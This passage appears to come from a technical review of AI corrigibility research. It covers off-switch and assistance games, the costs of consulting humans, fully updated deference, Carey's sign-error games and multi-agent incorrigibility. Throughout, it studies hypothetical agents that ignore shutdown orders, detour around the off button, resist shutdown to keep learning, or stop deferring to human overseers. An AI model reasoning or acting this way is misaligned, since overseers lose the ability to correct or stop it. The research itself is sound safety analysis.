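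Suppose the user in the File Deletion Game cares about being consulted before any code runs, but the payoff doesn't include this. Always waiting lowers the payoff by 3/4 on average and adds a consultation in the half of cases where the code is legacy, so the payoff falls by an average of 1.5 per additional consultation. If the user values each additional consultation at more than 1.5, the agent should always wait, even though it calculates that acting is better.

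So a negative Δ accurately describes the agent's incentive, but it doesn't show that the agent is serving the human badly. An outside observer usually can't tell whether an agent bypassed its user because it knows something useful or because its payoff leaves something out. This is a good reason to keep a definition that counts both as failures, and to investigate when a failure occurs. In the File Deletion Game, an investigation would lead to a better design, because an agent that can tell the human which code it has will always wait and produce better results.

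That solution works only if the human can understand what the agent reports. This is easy when one word is enough, as with the code or the warehouse shelf. It is much harder when the agent's reasons depend on more evidence than anyone has time to read. The agent can then give only a partial explanation, and the results on limited communication do not guarantee that this will make it defer more.

Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", meaning that they arise often in the real world. In these examples, the human answers without seeing something the agent knows and can't pass on. A permission prompt that shows the exact command to a user who understands it would remove the problem from the File Deletion Game. The results also describe the best possible pair of policies, which may be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach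 a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A trained agent may therefore learn a different policy and ask more or less often than these examples predict.

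## When asking is costly or the agent acts more than once

Apart from the warehouse robot, every agent so far could put its question to the human at no cost. Real questions take up somebody's time, and the work may have to stop until the answer arrives. If a question costs c, in the same units as U, then waiting is worth u(wait) − c. The agent therefore waits only if

Δ ≥ c

where Δ is still its incentive to wait when asking is free.

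Suppose a routine action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.99, because the human vetoes the action in the harmful case. The difference, Δ, is 0.20, so the agent stops asking if a question reduces the payoff by more than that. Over a hundred such actions, the human would have to answer a hundred questions to prevent, on average, one loss of 20.

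When the agent expects the action to do good, Δ with this human equals the expected harm H, so even a small chance of disaster can justify asking. If the routine action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000, H would be 2, and the agent would ask even if asking reduced the payoff by up to 2, ten times the earlier amount.

The cost of asking also affects actions that the agent expects to do harm. Suppose an action is worth −1 with probability 0.99 and +20 with probability 0.01. Δ is again 0.20. If asking costs more than that, the agent drops every such action without asking, and the human never hears about the few that would have been worth +20.

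When asking is free and the human never errs, an agent with a normally distributed belief always asks, however confident it is. Any positive cost of asking limits how confident the agent can be and still ask. The table gives this limit for σ = 1.

| Cost of a question | Furthest μ can be from 0 before the agent stops asking | Chance at that point that the human would overrule the agent |
|---|---|---|
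| 0 | No limit | – |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.4 | The agent never asks | – |

A designer could also penalize the agent for bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a penalty for disabling the switch as one way to extend their game. If the penalty for acting without permission is 0.10, the agent will ask about the routine action when c is at most 0.30. But if c already includes the question's full burden on the human, the human would be better off if the agent didn't ask when c is between 0.20 and 0.30.

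Tong separates the cost of asking from the further cost of stepping in. When the warehouse robot detects a failing bracket, a request costs 100, and a refusal prevents a loss of 840 if the operator cares about safety, which the robot believes with probability b. If the operator understands the warning, asking is worthwhile when b × 840 is more than 100, so b must be above about 0.12. If stepping in cost a further 340, the saving would shrink to 500 and b would have to be above 0.20. How often brackets fail doesn't affect this threshold, because the robot asks only after it has found a bad one.

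### Asking as a signalling game

Benavoli and colleagues include the cost of communication in a fuller model, a signalling game. The agent learns about the human's utilities from a message made up of choices between pairs of options, then acts, defers to the human or does nothing. When messages are free, their results agree with those for the original game. The agent has no reason to avoid deferring to a human who never errs, and it will defer to one who does err only if it is uncertain.

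As in the original game, the guarantee for a human who never errs requires the agent's payoff to be the human's utility. It also requires both parties to start with the same known probabilities for the human's tastes and mistakes, which Benavoli and colleagues think is unlikely in real applications.

In a further variant of the game, the cost of communication is proportional to the length of the messages. The agent has already received the human's choices, so the cost of those messages is the same whatever it does next, but deferring adds the cost of one more exchange. An agent with no uncertainty now never defers, even to a human who never errs, because its Δ is at most 0 and therefore below any positive cost. An uncertain agent defers if its Δ is at least as large as the expected cost of the extra exchange.

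That cost is hard to set in this model because choices between pairs of options reveal an order of preference but no natural unit for measuring a cost. Benavoli and colleagues suggest setting it at a fixed fraction of the absolute value of the status quo's utility. This is awkward because the zero point of a utility scale is a convention. In the off-switch game the status quo has a utility of exactly 0, so under this rule every question would have a cost of 0.

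Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their off switch not to penalise the agent for sending messages. This advice has a drawback if answering the questions takes time. If each question reduces the human's utility by 0.50 and the agent ignores this, it will ask about every routine action, and the human will lose 0.30 each time compared with letting it act. Somebody who distrusts the agent's probabilities might still gladly accept this loss.

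An agent that asks often may still serve its user poorly. In their longer paper, Benavoli and colleagues compare several rules for choosing proposals. One rule, which they call "corporate", picks whatever the human is most likely to approve. They chose the name because the rule generates many messages, and they note that most AI companies now offer pay-per-use plans and so earn more from frequent use. If the agent knows the human's tastes and the human never errs, the human will approve any improvement on the status quo, so the rule gives the agent no reason to propose the best one. With ten possible improvements worth 1 to 10, the agent could propose them in ascending order and get ten approvals, when proposing the best first would have required only one.

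Benavoli and colleagues model a human who cannot give a clear answer when the utilities of two options are too close to tell apart. If the agent defers in such a case, the result is two possible payoffs, one for each option, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision.

Suppose the human cannot distinguish utilities that differ by 2 or less, and the penalty when she cannot choose is 0.1. The agent thinks its action is worth 10 with probability 0.3, 1 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.1, so the expected value of acting is 3.2. The human would approve the action if it were worth 10 and veto it if it were worth −4. If it is worth 1, she cannot choose, and the payoff after the penalty is either 0.9 or −0.1. The expected value of deferring is therefore either 3.54 or 2.94. Benavoli and colleagues consider two criteria: an agent that uses the lower figure acts without asking, and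 one that uses the higher figure defers.

Options can also be incomparable because the human cares about several things at once. In a customer-service example, each outcome includes the company's cash flow and whether the company followed its returns policy. If a customer truthfully reports a faulty product, refusing a refund keeps the cash but breaks the policy, so neither refusing nor refunding is better in both respects. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, no alternative is better than deferring in every respect. This is weaker than saying that deferring is best, because the agent may be unable to rank its options. The off-switch definition of corrigibility compares single numbers, so applying it here would require a new rule.

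### A hundred rounds

All these agents make only one decision. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examined what happens to the off-switch result when an agent makes more than one decision, when its overseer makes mistakes, and when asking questions carries a penalty.

In Freedman and Gleave's version, the agent chooses among *conditional plans*, which specify what it will do after each possible reply. In the original game, the only plan that involves asking is to propose an action and obey the reply. Their version also lets the agent propose one action and then do a different one if the human says "off". The agent can also skip a turn. Because the agent can now disobey an "off", it counts as corrigible only if it both asks and obeys the reply.

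Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and there are two possible actions. Action a is worth −1 each time and action b is worth +1, but only the human knows this. The agent proposes a, and the human, who can say only "yes" or "off", says "off". The agent correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would switch off, but with 99 rounds left it does better to ignore the instruction, skip the rest of the turn and propose b in the next round. If the human approves, the agent can do b 99 times, for a total of 99, and if the human refuses, it has lost nothing by asking.

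If the agent obeyed, saying "off" to a would also lose the human 99 rounds of b. A rational human might therefore do better to approve the harmful action a, lose 1 and let the agent move on to b.

Freedman and Gleave solve this by adding a third reply, "don't do this, but stay on". A human who wants b but not a can now say so. If the human says "off" when this reply is available, the agent can conclude that none of its other actions is worth doing either, so it has no reason to stay on. But it only weakly prefers to obey, because idling for the remaining rounds is worth 0, the same as switching off.

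A small chance of human error breaks that tie. Suppose the agent hears "off" but thinks there is a 5% chance that the human misspoke and that b is worth 1 per round. Staying on to ask about b is then worth up to 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 over the 99 remaining rounds, against 0 for switching off. With only ten rounds left, it is worth up to 0.50. An agent with more rounds left therefore needs less doubt about an order to stop before it will disregard it.

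Freedman and Gleave expect people to misjudge plans more often as the plans get longer and more complicated. They propose that the human approve only plans in which the agent asks before each small, simple action. People can see at a glance whether a plan does this, and they should rarely misjudge the small actions.

This remedy for human error brings back the problem of cost because it needs a question in every round. If the actions are like the routine one above and each question costs 0.50, asking over 100 rounds costs the human 50 and prevents an average loss of 20. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. The best plan will usually include some actions that the agent takes without asking.

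Even if questions are worth asking one at a time, the agent may do better with bulk approval. If each question lowers the human's utility by 0.15, a hundred questions lower it by 15 and prevent a loss of 20, for a net gain of 5. Suppose the human could instead read a list of all hundred actions and strike out half of the harmful ones, and that reading it lowered the human's utility by only 3. The net gain would be 7. An agent that maximises the human's utility would send the list, although half the harm would still occur.

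### Corrigibility as a matter of degree

Because small, reasonable changes to the game broke the result, Freedman and Gleave warn against expecting proofs of corrigibility to carry over to real systems. But their agents mostly failed in mild ways. The agent that ignores "off" in the 100-round game pauses and asks about something else instead of doing a. They therefore propose treating corrigibility as a spectrum, and call for research on what would count as "sufficiently corrigible" and whether anyone can limit the harm such an agent might do.

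In a comment on the post, Gleave went further and doubted that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. Gleave thought an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure would be better than one that asks before every minor action, as long as its uncertainty is accurate.

The mild failures come mainly from the first change to the game. An agent that stops asking because the penalty for asking is too high will take unreviewed actions, and some of them will be harmful. If the human never errs, this harm is limited, because the agent acts without asking only when the expected harm from the action, H, is less than the penalty for asking, c. If c is 0.25, for instance, the agent would take the routine action without asking and cause an average loss of 0.20. Freedman and Gleave were looking for this kind of limit, but it depends on the agent's probabilities being right.

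One commenter doubted that people can safely judge small actions one at a time. For example, a person asked to approve each bit that an AI system sends over the internet would see nothing dangerous in any single bit, and could let through a harmful program without understanding it. Freedman shared this concern and added that how finely to divide an agent's work is an unsolved problem with no obvious answer. "Make paperclips" could be one action, but so could running a paperclip factory or bending one piece of wire. This problem undermines dividing a task into smaller steps as a remedy for human error, because the person's answers may become less useful even as each question becomes easier.

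The same commenter objected to placing assistance games on the spectrum at all. In an assistance game, people can correct the agent's beliefs about its objective, but not the way it forms those beliefs. The commenter called this "object-level corrigibility" and wanted an agent that accepts correction at every level. Freedman replied that the claim covered only some of the behaviours in the post, such as pausing for more information after an order to switch off. He added that it was still unclear whether these behaviours form a coherent class. The 100-round example supports this claim, which is much more modest than the claim that assistance games produce nearly corrigible agents.

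### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models how an agent that cannot ask about everything chooses when to ask. The game has many steps. At each step, a fixed, already trained system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and at the same time the human chooses whether to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The model does not require the agent to be unsure what the human wants.

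Overman and Bayati's central guarantee is that if an agent switches from asking to playing in one situation and does at least as well by its own standards, the human does at least as well too. This holds under two assumptions.

The game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is a single function, called the potential, such that whenever one party alone changes its policy, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The human's payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The other assumption, which Overman and Bayati call *ask-burden*, is that this remainder does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking. Roughly, the human must get no benefit from being asked beyond any change in the potential.

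Suppose the agent gains 2 by playing, so the potential rises by 2. If the human's remainder rises by 0.5 because there is one fewer interruption, the human gains 2.5. But if the human values being consulted at 3, the remainder falls by 3 and the human loses 1. The ask-burden assumption rules out the second case.

The assumption that the human's remainder never falls when the agent stops asking is strong, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. In a potential game, the change in the human's remainder equals the human's gain minus the agent's gain, so the assumption means that the human gains at least as much as the agent whenever the agent stops asking.

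The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two parties the same payoff, as the off-switch game does. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the guarantee is then straightforward. They also describe a version in which oversight always means shutdown and the payoffs can differ. The guarantee then requires the proposed action and its consequences to be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. The coffee robot would not meet this condition if it valued coffee more than the human did, and people want an off switch for just this kind of case.

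Overman and Bayati prove a weaker guarantee for when the human's and the agent's payoffs are nearly the same. If each party's payoff at each step differs from a shared payoff by at most κ, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent benefits from playing. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a payoff that comes one step later. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40, so small differences at each step can allow a large loss over a long task.

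A second theorem covers agents and humans that share a payoff with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If they can avoid unsafe actions altogether, some pair of policies does so with the least possible oversight, and neither party can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing on its own without giving up safety. To use this result, a designer must specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, the kind of task the off-switch game was meant to avoid.

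Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a simulated grid. They trained a system to reach a goal, then put lava across its usual routes. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so it oversaw the system by replacing the proposed move with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring any detour, a review was therefore worthwhile if it reduced the chance of entering lava by more than 0.4 percentage points. The two parties learned their policies separately from the shared payoff. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and both parties settled on intervening in about 28% of steps.

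They then trained two language models on office and household tasks, one as the agent and the other in the human's place. In one task, the agent gives guests access to a smart lock without clear instructions about who should get in or for how long. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

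By the second theorem, a good pair of policies exists, but the two parties can also get stuck in a bad one. If the human always trusts the agent, asking incurs a penalty of 0.1 and changes nothing, so the agent does better to play. If the agent always plays, overseeing incurs the same penalty and also changes nothing, so the human does better to trust. This pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither party gains by changing its policy alone, even with lava straight ahead. The standard guarantee for parties that learn separately in a potential game is only that they approach some Nash equilibrium. In Overman and Bayati's simulations, the parties avoided the bad equilibrium, but the theorems do not rule it out.

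Tong's warehouse robot is in a similar trap when the operator does not treat its requests as warnings. Tong also studies the case where this situation repeats. Suppose the operator understands what a request means only after she has answered it. The first request then prevents nothing, but she refuses from the next round on. Because the benefit arrives a round late, asking is better than never asking only if b is above 100/(840γ). With γ = 0.9, the delay raises the threshold from about 0.12 to 0.13.

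The operator can also learn from accidents. If the bracket is failing, the robot topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time. Neither happens when the shelf is sound. The other 10% of the time, the pick looks normal and the shelf becomes unstable later. That result is twice as likely with a failing bracket, so it raises her estimate of the danger from 30% to 46%. She refuses requests once her estimate passes 34%, so she would refuse from the second round on, whatever happened in the first. Tong does not settle which way of learning is better in general. With these numbers, a request that she understands too late lowers the payoff by 100 without protecting anyone.

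## When the agent's beliefs are wrong or already settled

An agent that works with a human over many rounds also learns about them from their answers and from whatever else it can observe. As it becomes more certain of U, it has less reason to wait. The human loses little if the agent stops asking because it has learned the truth, but an agent that has become certain of something false stops asking when the human's veto would be most useful.

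### How learning ends deference

Suppose that β is 1 and that the agent's belief about an action has mean 0.4 and variance 1. The boundary σ²/(2β) is 0.5, so the agent waits. It then gets a reading of U with noise of variance 1, perhaps from the user's reaction to a similar action. The reading counts for as much as the original belief, so the new mean is halfway between the two and the variance falls to 0.5. If the reading is also 0.4, the mean stays the same but the boundary drops to 0.25, so the agent now acts without asking.

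The reading has made the agent harder to persuade without making the action look any better. An agent that expects an action to do good waits only if a "no" would lower its estimate of U to 0 or below, as the following table shows.

| Readings so far, averaging 0.4 | Variance | Boundary | Estimate of U after a "no" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.055 |
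| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.394 | −0.158 |

Most readings would move the mean. Before the first reading, the agent should expect a 58% chance that it will end up acting alone, an 18% chance that it will switch itself off and only a 24% chance that it will still prefer to ask.

If U really is 0.4, the user is better off with the agent that has stopped asking. The user would refuse such an action 40% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.24 and acting is worth 0.4. But suppose the user is polite and reacts well to everything, so that every reading is 3.4 too high and U is really −3. At the start, the agent would have asked and the user would have refused 95% of the time, so the agent's mistaken estimate would probably have done no harm. After 100 readings, the agent puts the chance of harm at about 3 in 100,000 and no longer asks, and a refusal would barely change its estimate.

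More evidence made this agent worse because it assumed the readings were unbiased. An error in the assumptions an agent uses to interpret its evidence is called *misspecification*. The agent can't correct it by learning more, because it interprets everything it learns with the same assumptions.

This agent would also have a reason to consult another source of information instead of the human, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues feared. At the start, waiting for the human is worth 0.43, while disabling the switch, taking one reading and then choosing between acting and switching off is worth 0.53.

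### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a more general version of this problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He was responding to the hope that an AI unsure of its goal will let people shut it down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't.

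In Yudkowsky's example, an AI believes that one of three utility functions is true. It has begun to favour the first when it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. Because it believes that people act roughly in line with the true function, it rules out the first and gives each of the other two a probability of one half. It could then pick one, look for a compromise, or shut down and leave people to pursue what they want.

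Suppose the AI achieves 10 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, so picking one at random is worth 5. A compromise between the two is worth 6, and people left to themselves achieve 7. The AI then prefers to shut down, even though it is more capable than people are, because they know what to aim for. This result depends on the compromise scoring lower than what people achieve. Yudkowsky points out that if the two candidate functions were making paperclips and making staples, filling half the universe with each would probably score better than anything people would do.

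He then adds an option in which the AI avoids shutdown, learns from people which function is true, and pursues that one. With the same payoffs, this option is worth 10, or 8 if the AI would identify the right function only 80% of the time. Both are better than 7, so the AI resists shutdown.

Giving the AI uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not prevent this. The AI defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the true function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour doesn't reflect the function, the AI has no reason to defer, so it will average over the candidate functions and treat the result as a fixed goal.

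The problem can also arise long before the AI has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually do better without people, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it knows enough. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing the rule it uses to learn its goal, because a different rule would give it a different goal.

None of this matters if the AI ends up with the right goal. Yudkowsky says alignment would then be solved and people could let the AI act. But he wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet proposed a formal *prior* (the belief an agent starts with, before any evidence) that would reliably lead to the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the failure with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which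 colour that is. People could correct its choice of colour but not its plan to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky thought a solution might require an AI that expects its reasoning about its goal to go wrong, even after it has taken that expectation into account. This is difficult because an agent that has just updated on evidence normally thinks its updated plan is good.

An agent can be certain of its goal, though, and still value oversight. *The Veto Variable* defines a "settled" agent as one that sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as information or as a way of catching its mistakes. A software agent that knows exactly what its user wants but sometimes deletes the wrong folder is not settled. In the off-switch game, such an agent is still uncertain about U, because U depends on what the action will do.

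### Carey's sign error

Yudkowsky's argument is informal. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked through the effect of a wrong model in a series of small games. The paper appeared at a conference on AI ethics in 2018. The games build on Milli and colleagues' model of obedience, in which the system can overrule the human's recommendations.

The human's reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. The system can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Normally the system has this formula and needs only to learn θ. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error gives it the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The system doesn't know that its formula could be wrong. For each game, Carey checks whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected reward.

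In the first game, nobody can shut the system down. A faulty system estimates the gamble's value as either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it gambles regardless of what the human recommends. It loses 50 whenever θ is 1. This happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the expected reward by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected reward is −1.05.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has chosen the gamble but before it takes effect. The faulty system ignores the order. We can see why by calculating Δ for the choice between continuing and waiting for the human's decision. A system with the correct formula thinks that continuing is worth 2 or −50, so if the human always answers correctly, Δ is 1. The faulty system is just as uncertain about θ, but it thinks that continuing is worth 2 or 54, both better than shutdown. It therefore interprets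 any shutdown order as a mistake by the human, which it expects less than 1% of the time, so its Δ is slightly below 0.

The faulty system has plenty of uncertainty, but about the wrong thing, so the earlier theorems don't protect against the error. Carey explains that they assume the system reaches correct beliefs about the human's reward, which a system with the wrong formula may never do. Carey adds that a wrong prior could have the same effect as a sign error.

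The remaining games test possible repairs. In all of them, the programmers have hard-coded the system to shut down when the human tells it to. The payoffs of 100 and 0.01 below come from the 2018 version.

| The repair | What a faulty system does | Can the human expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded shutdown | Gambles, then shuts down when told to | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but the system can take a detour around the button | Takes the detour | No |
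| Detour available, and the system gets 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a correct system | No, 0 |
| Detour costs 0.01, and the system gets as much for shutting down as for continuing | Lets the human shut it down | Yes |
| The same, but the detour gains 0.01 | Takes the detour | No |

The first repair works because the human can tell the system to take the safe option and then order a shutdown if it gambles anyway. A correct system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach the gamble by a route where nobody can press the button, it takes that route, because it thinks the human might press the button by mistake and it would then lose 2 or 54.

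The last two repairs compensate the system for shutting down, much as Soares and colleagues did to make their agent indifferent to its button. The result then depends on whether the 0.01 is a gain or a cost. Carey thinks a gain is about as realistic as a cost, since the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power.

### A small module that somebody has checked

Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain agents are no substitute for a working shutdown button. People want the button for the case in which everything else has failed, including the prior and the reward formula, so it should not depend on either being free of errors. Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify rigorously. The rest of the system would have to meet three conditions, even if much of it were misspecified:

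- The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

The hard-coded games suggest that the first condition is easy to meet. The detour shows that the second is hard to meet, because a correct module is useless if the faulty part of the system can avoid it. The third is needed because an indifferent system would give up the module for a gain of 0.01.

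No design in Carey's paper meets all three. Carey considered letting the human decide whenever the system is indifferent, but a fully compensated system is indifferent whenever it could shut down, so it would never decide for itself at those points. Carey still thought it quite feasible to describe a suitable system within the assistance game framework. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of this work, presents the module as an additional line of defence for systems that learn their utility function, so it need not replace learning.

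Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. Suppose the human repeatedly orders a good action, but the robot's model doesn't distinguish it from a bad one, which the robot always carries out instead. The robot will appear to predict every order correctly, so it will pass the test and keep carrying out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

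More recently, Benavoli and colleagues proposed giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the system's tasks. In Carey's second game, a faulty system would then obey even though it expected to gain 54 by continuing, because no finite gain could outweigh the instruction. This protects the instruction from errors in the task formula, as Carey wanted. But somebody still has to specify the priority correctly, and it would have to cover indirect ways of preventing people from giving the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues also found that a preference for obeying shutdown instructions is hard to learn from data, because whether the human prefers shutdown depends on what the human has just said.

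### Is misspecification the real fault?

Some researchers think these criticisms target a claim nobody made. In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave wrote that, as far as Gleave knew, the inventors of assistance games never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. Gleave added that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. The original paper supports this reading, since it lists misspecification among the questions still to explore.

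But Gleave also thought that Carey's criticism becomes more serious once an agent has stopped learning. If an assistant is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream, a request for chocolate won't persuade it otherwise. It may decide that the user is biased against admitting to such a plain taste. An assistant that was still uncertain might have believed the user.

A commenter on the same post argued that Freedman and Gleave should have put less emphasis on human error, because errors do little harm if the agent knows exactly how people go wrong and its prior includes their true values. For example, if a user always says the opposite of what they want, an agent that knows this can learn from each answer whether the action is good. If the agent can then choose for itself, it will serve the user perfectly. It would still fail the off-switch definition, because in the game the user's wrong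 answer takes effect, which makes waiting the agent's worst option. An agent can therefore be incorrigible in this sense and still be harmless, provided its model of the human is right.

The same reasoning applies to fully updated deference. If the true utility function is among the AI's candidates and the AI interprets its evidence correctly, it is right that people will be better off if it avoids shutdown. In the example above, they get 10 instead of 7. So the objection works only if the prior or the model of the human is wrong.

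This diagnosis is fair, but uncertainty still doesn't safeguard against a bad prior. Many people want an off switch because they doubt anybody can write the right prior. If they are correct, an incentive that depends on the right prior can't help them. Uncertainty does protect against mistakes the agent's model allows for. The agent in the first example was wrong about U by 3.4 at the start, and it would still have asked. Carey seems right to demand a separate mechanism for the mistakes the model rules out.

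Agrawal and colleagues mention Carey's criticism in a footnote, but their definition can't detect a sign error, because it uses only the agent's own beliefs.

### Can the model be broad enough?

Freedman agreed that misspecification is a severe problem and described two responses. Researchers could build better models of people, or build agents that remain uncertain about which model is right. Freedman preferred the second, because removing every error from a model of human behaviour seems impossible. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* likewise describes modelling people accurately as an open research topic after decades of work.

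The example of the polite user shows how the second approach could help. Suppose the agent allows for a constant bias in its readings, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 9. However many readings it takes, it can't tell whether the action is good or the bias makes it look good, so the variance of its belief about U never falls below 0.9 and the boundary stays above 0.45. If the readings average 0.4, the agent goes on asking indefinitely, and the human vetoes the action. If the bias had a variance of 1 instead, the boundary would fall towards 0.25 and the agent would soon stop asking. The approach therefore works only if someone thinks to include bias in the agent's model and the variance assigned to it is large enough.

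In 2017 Carey argued that a system would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities was intractable. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that assistance games can now be much larger. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person has in mind, whereas earlier work used fewer than 20 goals. However, this prior covers only Minecraft structures. The assistant also still needs a model of how people respond to its actions, and the models in earlier work could differ greatly from real behaviour.

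A wrong model of the human can cause problems even if the agent's prior includes the true goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. From the current stack, the shape the person wants requires the next block to go on the side, while the other shape allows it to go on the side or on top.

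The robot assumes that the person chooses each move as if working alone. If they wanted the first shape, they would certainly place a block on the side. If they wanted the other, they would do so half the time. A block on the side therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave that shape a probability b, its new probability is

2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. A robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore finish that shape whichever move the person makes, even if the person is perfectly rational and even though the true goal is in the robot's prior.

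Changing the robot's model of the person removes this limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can identify the first shape as soon as the person puts a block on the side. This result holds for a restricted class of games in which people can signal each goal with a different action. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would misread people who weren't trying to teach it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. They call this robot corrigible in a wider sense than the off-switch definition, meaning that the person can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at first.

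*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises doubts about whether a utility function is the right way to describe what people value. An assistance game assumes that it is, and represents uncertainty only about which utility function a person has. If that assumption is wrong, the agent cannot learn of its mistake, even if it considers every possible utility function.

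## When other agents are present

When a company runs several agents at once, one agent's action can change the value of another's. Agrawal and colleagues stated the single-agent definition as a baseline for this case. They found that agents that would each wait for approval when run alone may not wait when run together.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a similar problem in agents that learn from experience. A learning method is safely interruptible if human interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. But self-driving cars that each use such a method can still learn the wrong thing as a group, because each car also learns from how the others behave, and interruptions change that behaviour.

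### Individual and group corrigibility

Agrawal and colleagues study a game in which each agent controls one action and chooses to act, wait or switch itself off. All the agents choose at the same time. An agent is *individually corrigible* if it meets the single-agent definition when all the other agents are off.

Agrawal and colleagues define corrigibility for groups using *pure* Nash equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random and none would do better by changing only its own choice. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options. They call a group incorrigible if, in some equilibrium, at least one agent strictly prefers not to wait. A group with no pure equilibrium is therefore neither corrigible nor incorrigible.

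In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. They chose the payoffs for illustration. The first number in each cell is system 1's payoff.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
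| System 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system is individually corrigible because, when the other is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that waited while the other acted would get 2 instead of 3. The group is therefore incorrigible. Some trust would be enough to avoid the equilibrium in which both act. If a system is sure that the other will either act or wait, it does better to wait if it thinks the other has more than a one-third chance of waiting.

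### Two advertising campaigns

Trust would not be enough in the published paper's main example, because it is not an equilibrium for both agents to wait. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Campaign 1 would earn u₁ if it ran alone, and campaign 2 would earn u₂. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them and earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

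Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. It believes that its own campaign's profit is normally distributed with mean 0.48 and the other's with mean −0.48, both with standard deviation 1. The manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes according to the noisy policy with β = 1. When there are more than two options, the manager chooses each with probability proportional to exp(v/β), where v is the option's utility.

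What the manager can choose depends on which agents wait. If agent 1 launches its campaign and agent 2 waits, the manager can run campaign 1 alone or both campaigns. If both agents wait, the manager can run either campaign, both or neither. The agents expect these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
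| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

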